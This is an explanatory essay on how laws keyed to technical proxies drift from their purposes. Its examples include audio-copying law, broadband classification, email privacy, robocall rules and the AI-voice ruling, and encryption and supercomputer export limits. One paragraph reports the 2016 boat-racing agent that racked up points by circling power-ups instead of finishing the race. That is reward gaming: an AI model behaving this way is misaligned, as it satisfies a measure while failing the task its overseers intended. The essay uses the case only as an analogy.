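# How AI rules come to regulate imagined capabilities while missing real ones

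## What does it mean for a rule to regulate an ability that no system has?

A law on new technology must define its scope by a device, a technique, a number, or an ability that a machine has or may soon have. Lawmakers choose that definition based on what they know and expect at the time, and engineers then keep changing the technology. Lawmakers can therefore make two kinds of error. They may write a rule around an ability that no system has at the time, an *imagined capability*, or they may write no rule that covers an ability systems already have, a *missed capability*. Both errors occur in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and both long predate it. An American statute about home taping is a useful first example because Congress drafted it carefully and still made this kind of error.

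### The Audio Home Recording Act

In the mid-1980s, electronics makers brought digital audio recorders to the American market. Music copied from cassette to cassette picks up hiss with each generation, but a digital copy of a digital copy is nearly perfect, so record companies feared for their sales. In *Alliance of Artists & Recording Cos. v. Gen. Motors Co* (2018), a federal district court called digital audio tape (DAT) machines and similar devices an "existential threat" to the music industry of the time. The electronics makers were worried too, because nobody knew whether taping music at home was legal. The Supreme Court had held in 1984 that people may tape a television broadcast to watch it later, but the two industries could not agree on whether that reasoning applied to recorded music.

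They settled in 1991, and Congress turned the settlement into the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The D.C. Circuit's *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc* (2020) describes the bargain. Makers would build a system into every digital audio recorder that let the owner copy an original but blocked copies of copies. They would also pay a royalty of 2 percent of the price on recorders and 3 percent on blank media. In exchange, nobody could sue the makers, or people taping at home, over private copying. When President George H. W. Bush signed the bill, he promised an end to "unfettered copying of digital audio tapes", according to the Bush Presidential Library's *Statement signing Audio Home Recording Act 1992* (1992).

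Congress did not regulate digital copying as such. It regulated the "digital audio recording device", and it built that phrase out of nested definitions, which now stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*:

- A digital audio recording device is a consumer machine capable of making a "digital audio copied recording", with a recording function designed or marketed primarily for that purpose.
- A digital audio copied recording is a digital reproduction of a "digital musical recording".
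- A digital musical recording is a material object that holds "only sounds", plus minor material incidental to them. An object that also holds computer programs does not count, unless the programs merely help to play the sounds.

A compact disc passes the last test. A computer's hard drive, full of programs, fails it.

For a few years this hardly mattered, because the music on one compact disc would have filled hundreds of floppy disks and a single song took hours to download. Then MP3 compression shrank audio files to about a twelfth of their size, and Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a cassette-sized player that held roughly an hour of music copied from a personal computer. The record industry's trade association sued because the Rio had no copy-control system and Diamond paid no royalty.

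The Ninth Circuit's *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999) held that the Rio is not a digital audio recording device. To be one, it would have to make digital audio copied recordings, which means copying from either a digital musical recording or a transmission such as a radio broadcast. The Rio copies from a hard drive, which is not a digital musical recording because it holds much more than sounds, and it cannot copy from a transmission. The district court had resisted this reading because any maker could then escape the Act by passing the music through a computer first, which "would effectively eviscerate" it. The appeal judges granted that this might be true but replied that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole".

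Twenty-one years later, the D.C. Circuit extended the result to car stereos that copied compact discs directly onto a built-in hard drive, without a personal computer. The music side argued that the section of the drive reserved for music held only sounds. The judges answered that the relevant object was the whole drive.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, calls Congress's exclusion of computers bizarre and blames overconfidence, saying Congress assumed that DAT recorders would soon be in every home. Overconfidence was part of the reason, but the legislative record also points to a bargain. The bill originally used "phonorecord", an existing copyright term for any object in which sounds are fixed. After consulting the computer and telecommunications industries, Congress concluded that the word might cover technology it didn't want to regulate,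 and substituted the narrower definition. Diamond told the Ninth Circuit that the computer industry would otherwise have fought the bill. The idea of treating computers like tape decks had appeared in print while the royalty was still a proposal. A Los Angeles Times column, *A Call to Arms on Record Industry Home Taping 'Tax'*, mockingly asked why the music industry's logic would not justify a royalty on personal computers too.

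So the drafters knew that computers could record music, but they underestimated how much this would come to matter. DAT recorders existed in 1992 and could make perfect copies. The drafters imagined only that the recorders would become common in American homes. The Act is a mild case of regulating an imagined capability and a much clearer case of missing a real one.

### Purpose, trigger, outcome

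Any rule of this kind has a purpose, which is what its makers want to achieve, and a *trigger*, which is the condition that determines which products or people it covers. Its outcome is what happens once people obey, evade and enforce it. The trigger is usually a *proxy*, something easy to name or measure that stands in for what the lawmakers care about.

The standard example is legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imagined rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, and a bicycle or a toy car might be. Hart used such cases to show that an ordinary word has a settled core and a debatable fringe. But even when its words are clear, a rule can fit its purpose badly. If the only purpose is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is *over-inclusive*, because it also keeps out electric cars, which its purpose does not call for. If the purpose is to stop loud music, the rule is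 *under-inclusive*, because somebody can carry a loudspeaker in on foot.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who developed these two terms in a 1991 book on rules, did not treat every misfit as a defect. His example is the sign "Speed Limit 55". Its purpose is safe driving, and it fits that purpose badly, since some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. "Drive safely" would fit perfectly, but it would leave drivers, police and courts to make judgments that they may get wrong or abuse. With a numerical limit, drivers know how fast they may go, and police and courts can apply the rule the same way to everyone. Showing that a rule has gone wrong therefore means showing that the cases it catches needlessly or misses outweigh the benefits of a simple trigger.

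*The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines governance misspecification as what occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from technical AI safety research, where "specification" means telling a system what one wants from it. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race, assuming that it would earn points by finishing quickly. The agent scored higher by circling through the same power-ups, and it never finished the course. In this analogy, a law's purpose corresponds to doing well in the race, its text to the points, and its effect in the world to what the players actually do.

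Some parties bound by a rule read its text closely. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to rely on a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circuit. The treaty did not forbid this missile because, on the accepted reading, an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone around the Earth once. The two countries closed the gap only in 1979, with an agreement that named such missiles.

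A rule written for a future technology can be just as awkward when it also covers technology already in use. Nevada's legislature passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without active human intervention. Commentators soon noticed that automatic collision avoidance, already common in new cars, met the definition. The legislature repealed the law and wrote another to avoid nearly banning most new models.

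It can be hard to tell whether a rule is misspecified, because that depends on its purpose, and statutes that come out of compromise tend to have several. If Congress meant the 1992 Act to stop serial digital copying, it failed almost completely. But in the Rio case, the Ninth Circuit took the Act's main purpose to be protecting people who copy music for their own use, and found the Rio entirely consistent with that.

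### Four cases, and a date

People can easily confuse whether any system has a given ability with whether a rule covers it. Treating these as separate questions gives four cases.

| | Some system has the ability | No system has it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **A rule covers it** | Matched rule: digital tape recorders under the 1992 Act | Imagined capability: "black boxes" for unlocking digital works, 1998 |
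| **No rule covers it** | Missed capability: copying music by way of a hard drive | Harmless silence: gun-making at home by unskilled people, before 3D printers |

Tape recorders are the easy case because the machines existed, the definitions fitted them, and their makers owed the royalty. A rule counts as "matched" if it covers a real ability, even when covering it is unwise. Nevada's collision-avoidance systems are matched too, since they were real and the text covered them, though the law's purpose did not call for it.

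In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress banned the distribution of tools designed primarily to decrypt copyrighted works. Howard Coble, a congressman who helped to shape the law, said its drafters had aimed the ban at "black boxes", physical devices like the descramblers that people used to steal cable television. Pirates never adopted such boxes for digital works. Hackers instead posted decryption programs on the internet, and courts applied the ban to the programs, and even to links to them, despite the objection that computer code is protected speech. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts this as a failure because Congress banned more than it meant to and set off a constitutional dispute it had not foreseen.

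That seems too harsh, or at least it depends on how one describes what Congress imagined. The box never came, but within a few years ordinary people could strip the protection from a digital film, and the law's wording, "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof", was broad enough to cover that. Almost any prediction will look foolish if it is described narrowly, so anyone judging lawmakers' predictions has to choose a description first.

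The gun example is from *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021). People have always been able to make firearms at home, but few did because of the cost and skill required, so federal gun-control law deals with sale and transfer. Crootof and Ard do not consider this omission a drafting failure, since lawmakers cannot reasonably be expected to foresee everything. 3D printers later allowed people with no gunsmithing skill to download a file and print a weapon, and the once harmless omission became a missed capability even though the statute had not changed.

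A rule's place in the table can also change over time. An ability can be imaginary when a legislature votes and real five years later, so calling an ability "imagined" requires specifying a date. Until the ability exists, the rule may take money and attention and do nothing, but afterwards it may look like foresight. A rule that matches a real ability can also stop matching it, as happened to American export limits on supercomputers in the 1990s, when ordinary computers reached the performance threshold in the regulations.

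A rule's trigger can fail even when the forecast behind it is correct. The senators who reported the home-taping bill expected digital compact cassettes and mini-discs to join DAT, and they expected their new definition to spare Congress from revisiting the subject almost every year. Both formats did reach the market, but music moved to technologies that were not on the senators' list.

### Naming a technology, or not

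The trigger of a *technology-specific rule* names a device, a technique or a technical measure. The trigger of a *technology-neutral rule* is conduct or effect, whatever technology people use. American copyright law, for instance, restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed". Crootof and Ard treat the two as ends of a scale, which they illustrate with the park example. A town could ban AK-47s there, or guns, or weapons, or any activity that might hurt someone. Each broader ban covers more future inventions and leaves more for a judge to decide, and scholars disagree about where on the scale lawmakers should stop.

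Lawmakers can also misjudge where a rule falls on the scale. In 1990 the Senate considered a bill to require copy controls in digital audio tape recorders. The digital compact cassette was announced shortly before the hearings, and the bill's supporters could not agree on whether the bill covered it. To avoid that problem, the drafters of the 1992 Act wrote what they described as a technologically neutral text. Its definition of a digital musical recording mentions no brand or format. But the words "only sounds" reflect an assumption from the age of discs and tapes that recorded music is stored on an object of its own, and the Rio fell outside the Act because of that assumption.

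In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, written soon after the European Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in 2021, Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define which systems a rule covers, because existing definitions are vague and include systems that need no regulation, such as game-playing programs. Schuett proposes that they start from the risk they want to reduce and identify the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that cause it.

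The AI rules examined below rely mainly on three kinds of trigger. A *use* trigger depends on what people use a system for, such as recognising faces. A *training-compute* trigger depends on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations. A *capability* trigger depends on what a model can do, or what its developer suspects it can do.

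Of the three, the capability trigger comes closest to what lawmakers usually worry about, but a definition based on capability can still leave out a system that it should cover. Schuett gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. A law that defined AI by success in achieving goals would not cover it.

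## How did telecom law fare when it named particular technologies?

Between 1986 and 1996, Congress passed three communications statutes that judges and regulators have since had to apply to webmail, smartphones, broadband and cloned voices. The last, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, names hardly any technology in its main definitions. It classifies services by what they do for the customer, but those categories still stopped working well within a few years.

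### Carrying data and processing it

Under the 1996 Act, how heavily the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may regulate a company depends on which of two services it offers. The U.S. Code defines "telecommunications" as sending information of the user's choice to a place of the user's choice "without change in the form or content of the information". Anyone who offers this to the public for a fee provides a *telecommunications service*, "regardless of the facilities used". An *information service* offers "a capability" for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications".

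A company that offers a telecommunications service is a common carrier, like a railway. It must charge reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to its network, and pay into a fund that helps make service available everywhere. A company that offers only an information service has none of these duties.

The two categories go back to rules that the FCC wrote in 1980 for computer services sold over telephone lines, according to the Supreme Court's *National Cable & Telecommunications Assoc. et al. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). "Basic" service carried a phone call or a fax without altering it. In "enhanced" service, a computer acted on the subscriber's information. The FCC applied common-carrier rules only to basic service, because it thought them unwise in the fast-moving, competitive market for enhanced service.

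In 1996 this division matched the way people got online. A household's modem dialed an internet provider over the phone company's line, and the provider connected the household to the internet. More than 90 percent of online households connected this way in the late 1990s, and the internet providers typically owned no lines. According to the history in the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the FCC put internet access in the information category in 1998. That year it also put DSL, a faster way of sending data over copper phone wires, in the telecommunications category, and nobody in the proceeding disagreed.

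Cable companies then began to sell the line and the internet access as one product, and the definitions did not cover a product that combined them. In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband was only an information service, because customers never used the wire without also using the processing that came with it. Brand X, a small internet provider, and other companies challenged the decision. They wanted cable companies to be common carriers, which would have helped the challengers reach customers over the cable lines.

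The Supreme Court sided with the FCC, six to three. The case depended on the meaning of the word "offer". The majority reasoned that a company can be said to offer the finished product, as the consumer sees it, without offering each component. It found the word ambiguous, and the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another. In dissent, Justice Scalia agreed that a car dealer does not sell steel, but he compared the cable company to a pizzeria that denies offering delivery and says it merely bakes the pizza and brings it to your house. His less famous argument seems better. People with dial-up or DSL had to get the connection separately from the internet service, so a cable customer would naturally think of the package as two things.

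Since either reading was permissible, the FCC could change its mind, and it did so three times as the presidency changed hands.

The FCC first reversed itself in *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015). It wanted "net neutrality" rules that would stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or taking payment to speed some of it up. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2014 that the FCC could not treat broadband companies as common carriers while classing them as information services, so the FCC reclassified them. It argued that many people in 2002 had used home pages supplied by their broadband company, but that by 2015 they used the line mainly to reach other companies' services. It updated Scalia's example to a pizzeria whose drivers delivered for every restaurant in the neighbourhood.

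But the category came with decades of telephone regulation that the FCC did not want to apply to broadband. Because this trigger was too broad, the agency had to remove most of its consequences in the same order, setting aside 30 statutory provisions and more than 700 of its own rules.

A new majority reversed the decision in December 2017. The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) reads "capability" broadly, to include "potential ability", and maintains that the basic nature of internet service had not changed since the Brand X case. In 2024 the agency switched back. The FCC's *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet; Restoring Internet Freedom* (2024) relies on how broadband is "offered and perceived today". It gives the example of several companies controlled by the Chinese government, which the FCC had barred from providing telephone service in the United States on national security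 grounds but could not stop from selling broadband under the lighter category.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, and in January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's new order. The judges could now decide for themselves which reading of the Act was best, rather than defer to the FCC's if it was reasonable. They held that a company provides an information service if it offers customers the capability to work with information, even if it processes none itself. Broadband qualified because it at least lets customers "retrieve" what Netflix or Facebook has stored. The FCC objected that a telephone call would then be an information service too, since the caller retrieves information from whoever answers. The judges replied that "information" in the Act means recorded knowledge, which excludes the thoughts of a friend on the phone. Voicemail is recorded, but they treated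 it as an extra that does not turn telephone service into an information service.

The ruling also covered mobile phones. Under a 1993 amendment, common-carrier duties apply to mobile services connected to "the public switched network", and Congress told the FCC to define that term by regulation. In 2015 and again in 2024, the FCC defined it to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers, since people now made calls through apps. The judges rejected this definition, reasoning that "the" implied a single network, which in 1993 was the telephone network with its ten-digit numbers. They tied the term to the technology of 1993 even though Congress had given the FCC the power to define it.

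At the hearing, one judge called the extent of the FCC's authority a "close call", according to Law360's *MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule (FCC 24-52)* (2024). The court refused a rehearing in March 2025. That August, public interest groups decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, though they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong", according to Law360's *In re MCP No. 185* coverage. State net neutrality laws remained in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

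Whether the 1996 Act failed here depends on its purpose. The Sixth Circuit pointed out that the same Act declared a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". If that was the purpose, Congress wanted broadband to be lightly regulated. If the purpose was to make whoever controls the wire into a home carry traffic fairly, as telephone companies had to, the Act stopped achieving it once one company sold both the wire and the service. On either view, it is hard to defend definitions under which the classification of broadband changed four times between 2002 and 2025. The phrase "regardless of the facilities used" is about as neutral as legal wording gets, but the Act also assumed that businesses would keep providing transmission and internet access to customers separately, and they did not.

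### Old messages as abandoned messages

Congress relied on a more visible proxy, the age of a message, in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Police need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause, to read a message that has been in "electronic storage" with a provider for 180 days or less. After 180 days, the Act lets them use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or a court order with a lower standard of proof. With either one, they must notify the customer, though they can often delay the notice.

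The six-month line made sense for the email of the time. Subscribers dialled in and downloaded new messages, and providers soon erased their own copies because disk space was expensive. A message still on the server after six months was probably one that nobody wanted. The House committee that reported the bill understood that most systems kept messages for no more than a few months. It reasoned that a copy held for longer resembled an ordinary business record held by a third party, which police could already obtain without a warrant.

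Storage then became cheap. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it gave each user a gigabyte of free space and advertised that nobody would need to delete mail again. People began to keep their old mail, so the age of a message no longer indicated that its owner had abandoned it.

Like the 180-day line, the Act's definition of "electronic storage" reflected the technology of 1986. It covers temporary copies made in the course of transmission and copies kept for "backup protection". In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that a message left on the server after delivery can count as a backup of the one the user has downloaded. But it added that if the user keeps messages only on the server, they are not backups. In *United States v. Weaver* (2009), a federal judge in Illinois applied that remark to Hotmail and ordered Microsoft to comply with a subpoena for messages the user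 had already opened, even though they were less than 181 days old. On this reading, people who used webmail had weaker protection than people who downloaded their mail, for a reason that Congress had never considered.

A court eventually dealt with the problem on constitutional grounds. Federal agents suspected Steven Warshak's herbal supplement company of fraud, and in 2004 they asked his email provider, NuVox, to start saving copies of his incoming and outgoing messages. In 2005 they obtained about 27,000 of these with a subpoena and a court order, and Warshak learned of it a year later. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people can reasonably expect their email to be as private as their letters and phone calls. The Fourth Amendment therefore requires a warrant for the contents of email, however old the message is, and the Act is unconstitutional so far as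 it permits anything less. The court did not overturn Warshak's conviction on this ground, because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith.

Warshak used email much as Congress had imagined in 1986. The messages went to a computer at the user's end, and NuVox would have deleted its copies if the agents had not asked for them.

The decision binds courts in only four states, but the large email companies began to demand warrants everywhere. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat old email differently from new. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant for both, but the Senate never voted, so the 180-day line stayed in the statute. The 1986 Act failed in a worse way than the home-taping law. The 1992 Act merely failed to cover the Rio, while the 1986 Act, as storage improved, gave police access to more and more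 private correspondence that its drafters had not had in mind.

### The dialler and the voice

One sentence in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls on two separate grounds, which have aged very differently. Congress was responding to machines that called numbers at random or in sequence and played a recorded sales pitch. The machines rang hospital rooms and emergency lines, and could tie up every line in an office at once. The Act prohibits calls to mobile phones and certain other lines without the consent of the person called if the caller uses either an "automatic telephone dialing system" or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The ban on such voices also covers ordinary home lines. Anyone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

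The Act defines the dialling system as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. That accurately described the machines people complained about. But callers soon found it cheaper to dial from lists of likely customers, as the FCC observed in 2003, and dialling from a list requires no number generator.

In 2015 the FCC tried to broaden the definition of an autodialler by reading "capacity" to include what a device could do if somebody added the right software. The D.C. Circuit rejected this reading in 2018 because it would have made every smartphone an autodialler, and anyone who used one to call a friend without permission would have broken the law.

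The question reached the Supreme Court in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but he received text messages warning that someone had logged in to one from an unknown device, and he could not make them stop. Facebook's system stored phone numbers and texted them automatically, but it did not generate the numbers. The Court had to decide whether "using a random or sequential number generator" describes only "produce" or also "store". The law would cover Facebook's system only under the first reading, which includes any machine that stores numbers and dials them.

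All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sotomayor's opinion applies the phrase to both verbs and makes the same point about smartphones, which also store numbers and can dial them automatically. Duguid warned of a flood of robocalls and argued that the Court's reading would tie the law to obsolete machines. Sotomayor answered that updating the definition was a job for Congress and that the separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices still stood.

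In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. In February the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" within the meaning of the 1991 Act, so the Act's ban covered them without new legislation. The FCC also refused to exempt systems that sellers present as equivalent to a live agent.

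The dialler definition names a component inside the machine, so a caller can replace that component and annoy people exactly as before. The person who answers cannot tell the difference. "Artificial voice" describes what that person hears, whatever equipment produces it. If Congress had written only "prerecorded", the law would arguably not have covered a system that composes its replies during the conversation, since it plays no recording. "Artificial" excludes only a living speaker, so it could cover both the stilted speech synthesisers of 1991 and the convincing voice clones of 2024.

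Such broad wording also restricts people who use a synthetic voice to make their own calls because they can no longer speak. The FCC proposed an exemption for them in August 2024. The ruling on AI voices is also less secure than it first appeared, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial judges in private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act. A judge could in principle decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial", though the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

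### Regulating market power instead

The European Union took a different approach in 2002. Its member states had recently opened their telephone monopolies to competition, and telephone, television and computer networks were starting to carry one another's traffic. Regulators wanted to avoid separate laws for each kind of network, because such laws would have favoured some companies over others and needed rewriting with every new invention. They also thought the market should choose between technologies.

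The Framework Directive of that year therefore told national regulators to take "the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". According to its preamble, a neutral rule neither imposes nor favours a particular type of technology. This was a strong preference, but governments could still promote a specific service, such as digital television, when they had good reason.

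The directive covered any service that consisted wholly or mainly in the "conveyance of signals", whether by wire, radio, optical fibre or other electromagnetic means. Its preamble treated internet access, but not web content, as a communications service, even when one company sold both. Americans were about to litigate that problem for two decades. The heaviest duties fell on companies that a regulator had found to hold significant power in a particular market, rather than on every company in the category, and the directive warned against inappropriate obligations in markets that were just emerging.

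The EU's 2002 definition of a communications service worked for longer than the American categories did, but not indefinitely. Messaging services over the open internet came to replace phone calls and texts, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Gmail fell outside the definition because Google did not mainly convey signals. The EU had already adopted a new code in 2018 whose definition included such services.

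The American Act arguably succeeded where it followed a similar path. *Governing the AI transition* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls the 1996 Act "prescient" because Congress did not try to predict the path of technology. Congress instead let telephone and cable companies into each other's markets and told the FCC to deal with chokepoints, such as the line into the customer's home, that established companies could use to keep rivals out. The FCC took more than 100 actions to carry this out. The FCC's 1968 *Carterfone* decision, an older rule of the same type, supports the argument. As the FCC recalled in 2015, the decision let customers attach any useful device to the telephone network if it did not harm the network. This made room for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem without the FCC having to foresee them.

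Brookings concedes that "scale won", since telephone, cable and broadcasting companies merged into a few giants anyway. It also concedes that the Act did not address the emerging internet, but this is only partly true. Congress included an internet policy in the Act and told the FCC to encourage "advanced telecommunications capability", meaning high-speed connections over any technology. Almost no home had such a connection then, and the capability later arrived much as Congress had described it.

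The more serious difficulty is that rules about market structure also need conditions that determine when they apply. The main duties to open a network applied to telecommunications carriers. Once the FCC had classified cable broadband as an information service, those duties did not apply to the cable companies, and Brand X lost its claim to use their lines.

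## What happened when encryption and computers were regulated by number?

Judges argued for decades about the words Congress had used to describe communications services. American export officials often used numbers instead. In the 1990s they decided which encryption products a company could sell abroad largely by the length of the key, and which computers by how many operations they could perform per second. These limits were clear, but computing power kept getting cheaper, so a limit that once separated dangerous products from harmless ones no longer did so a few years later.

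### Forty bits, then fifty-six

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys until one works, which on average happens halfway through. There are 2^40 possible 40-bit keys, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^56 possible 56-bit keys, about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many.

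For most of the Cold War the United States treated encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In 1992 software companies and the government agreed on quick approval for mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. Officials wanted American companies to sell software abroad and American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages. They used key length as a proxy for whether the agencies could break a product's encryption. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one for Americans and one for export. Both used 128-bit keys, but the export version sent 88 of the bits in the open and kept only 40 secret.

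In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of a session encrypted by the export version and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, announced the answer in *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995). He had used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after trying a little more than half the possible keys. Another group had beaten him by two hours. Later in August, volunteers on the internet split the work on a second challenge and finished in under 32 hours. Netscape estimated that breaking one session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time, but a student soon broke one for $584.

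A key-length limit of this kind works only while an intelligence agency can break keys that a thief cannot. By 1995 thieves could break 40-bit keys too, just as banks were starting to let customers manage their accounts through Netscape. The limit also failed to prevent much of what it was supposed to stop, because foreigners could use strong encryption already available outside the United States, including a free software library written in Australia.

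The next step up was 56 bits, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government had adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977. At Doligez's speed, searching half of the DES keys would have taken more than 1,400 years. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration began to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the government to recover keys.

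The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought DES was too weak and built a machine to prove it. The machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998, EFF reported that the machine had found the right key after trying 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of networked computers. EFF was somewhat lucky, because 56 hours at that speed covers only about a quarter of the possible keys. A full search would have taken less than ten days, and the same machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

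Two months after a small charity showed that 56-bit keys offered little protection, the administration announced that companies could export products with such keys without the promise about key recovery. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had by then taken over encryption licensing, largely stopped regulating by key length. After a technical review, companies could sell products with keys of any length to private customers in every country except a few under embargo.

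Programmers had built the weak ciphers into web servers and browsers, and many servers went on accepting them after the rule ended. The export rules had also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. This limit was higher than the one for ciphers because mathematicians know much faster ways to attack public keys than trying every possibility. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, called FREAK and Logjam, in which someone intercepting the connection between a user and a website could make it fall back to a 512-bit key.

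In FREAK, an attacker could break a website's key with about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of the encrypted sites that browsers trusted were vulnerable at first, including the National Security Agency's. In Logjam, the researchers spent a week doing calculations for a single 512-bit number that many servers shared, and could then break each connection in about a minute. That one number exposed 7 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. The export limit had ended 15 years earlier and had never applied to sales inside the United States, but American users and websites were at risk too.

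### Supercomputers and MTOPS

Supercomputers seemed well suited to a numerical limit. Before the 1990s only a few existed, and almost all came from American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Governments feared that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. In June 1991, the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* announced that the United States and Japan had finished talks on controlling supercomputer exports. Under the controls, a supercomputer was any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

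The limit was easy to apply because it used theoretical speed, which an exporter could calculate from a machine's design without running a test. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) gives three steps: work out how fast each arithmetic unit in the machine could operate, adjust for the length of the numbers it handles, and combine the results for all the units. The final figure measures a machine's speed, whereas the training-compute thresholds in later AI rules count the total operations used to train a model.

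The limit soon began to rise. In 1994 the United States wanted to raise it to 2,000, but Japan objected and the two settled on 1,500. From 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into tiers by risk. The important limit became the one for Tier 3, a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | MTOPS | What the number decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Which machines counted as supercomputers |
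| February 1994 | 1,500 | Which machines counted as supercomputers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | What a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could get without a licence |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | The same |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | What could go to Tier 3 without a licence |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* dates the 85,000 limit to 2000, but it took effect on January 19, 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The limit was 436 times the 1991 figure, which works out to nearly one doubling a year. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 1991 figure defined a supercomputer, while the later limit capped sales to particular countries. From 1996 to 2001, when the numbers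 measure roughly the same thing, the limit doubled about every 17 months.

For several years the controls seem to have kept fast machines out of some countries. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checked whether foreign suppliers could have made the American limit pointless. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and the Japanese, German and British governments had similar controls. American companies reported losing no sales in Tier 3 countries to foreign rivals. One American official said that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that machines above that level were not freely available to Tier 3 countries from foreign suppliers.

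But a country could now build a fast computer out of slow ones. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers, connected by a network, that work on parts of a large calculation at the same time. Each computer can be far below the export limit. By 1999 people had used readily available components to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit for a single computer was 28,000 MTOPS when GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system of limits ineffective because of such clusters. The report included a photograph of one at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

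A cluster was not a perfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because its owners had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a manufacturer's software would have done. Calculations whose parts constantly exchange data also run badly over a slow network. MTOPS did not reflect this because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast a machine could fetch data from memory or move data between its parts. It was therefore also poor at ranking individual computers.

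By then, officials had largely stopped basing the limit on danger. In August 2000 they expected manufacturers to sell large numbers of eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The law required the president to report to Congress every military use of computers at the new level. GAO counted 172 such uses in a government-sponsored study but found only 22 in the president's report.

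It isn't clear that any single number could have identified the dangerous computers. According to the Congressional Research Service, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Even the 1994 limit would therefore have let through a computer powerful enough for that work. The Department of Energy believed that a country with a new nuclear program would probably build only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. What an experienced nuclear power could do with a faster computer depended heavily on its data from past tests.

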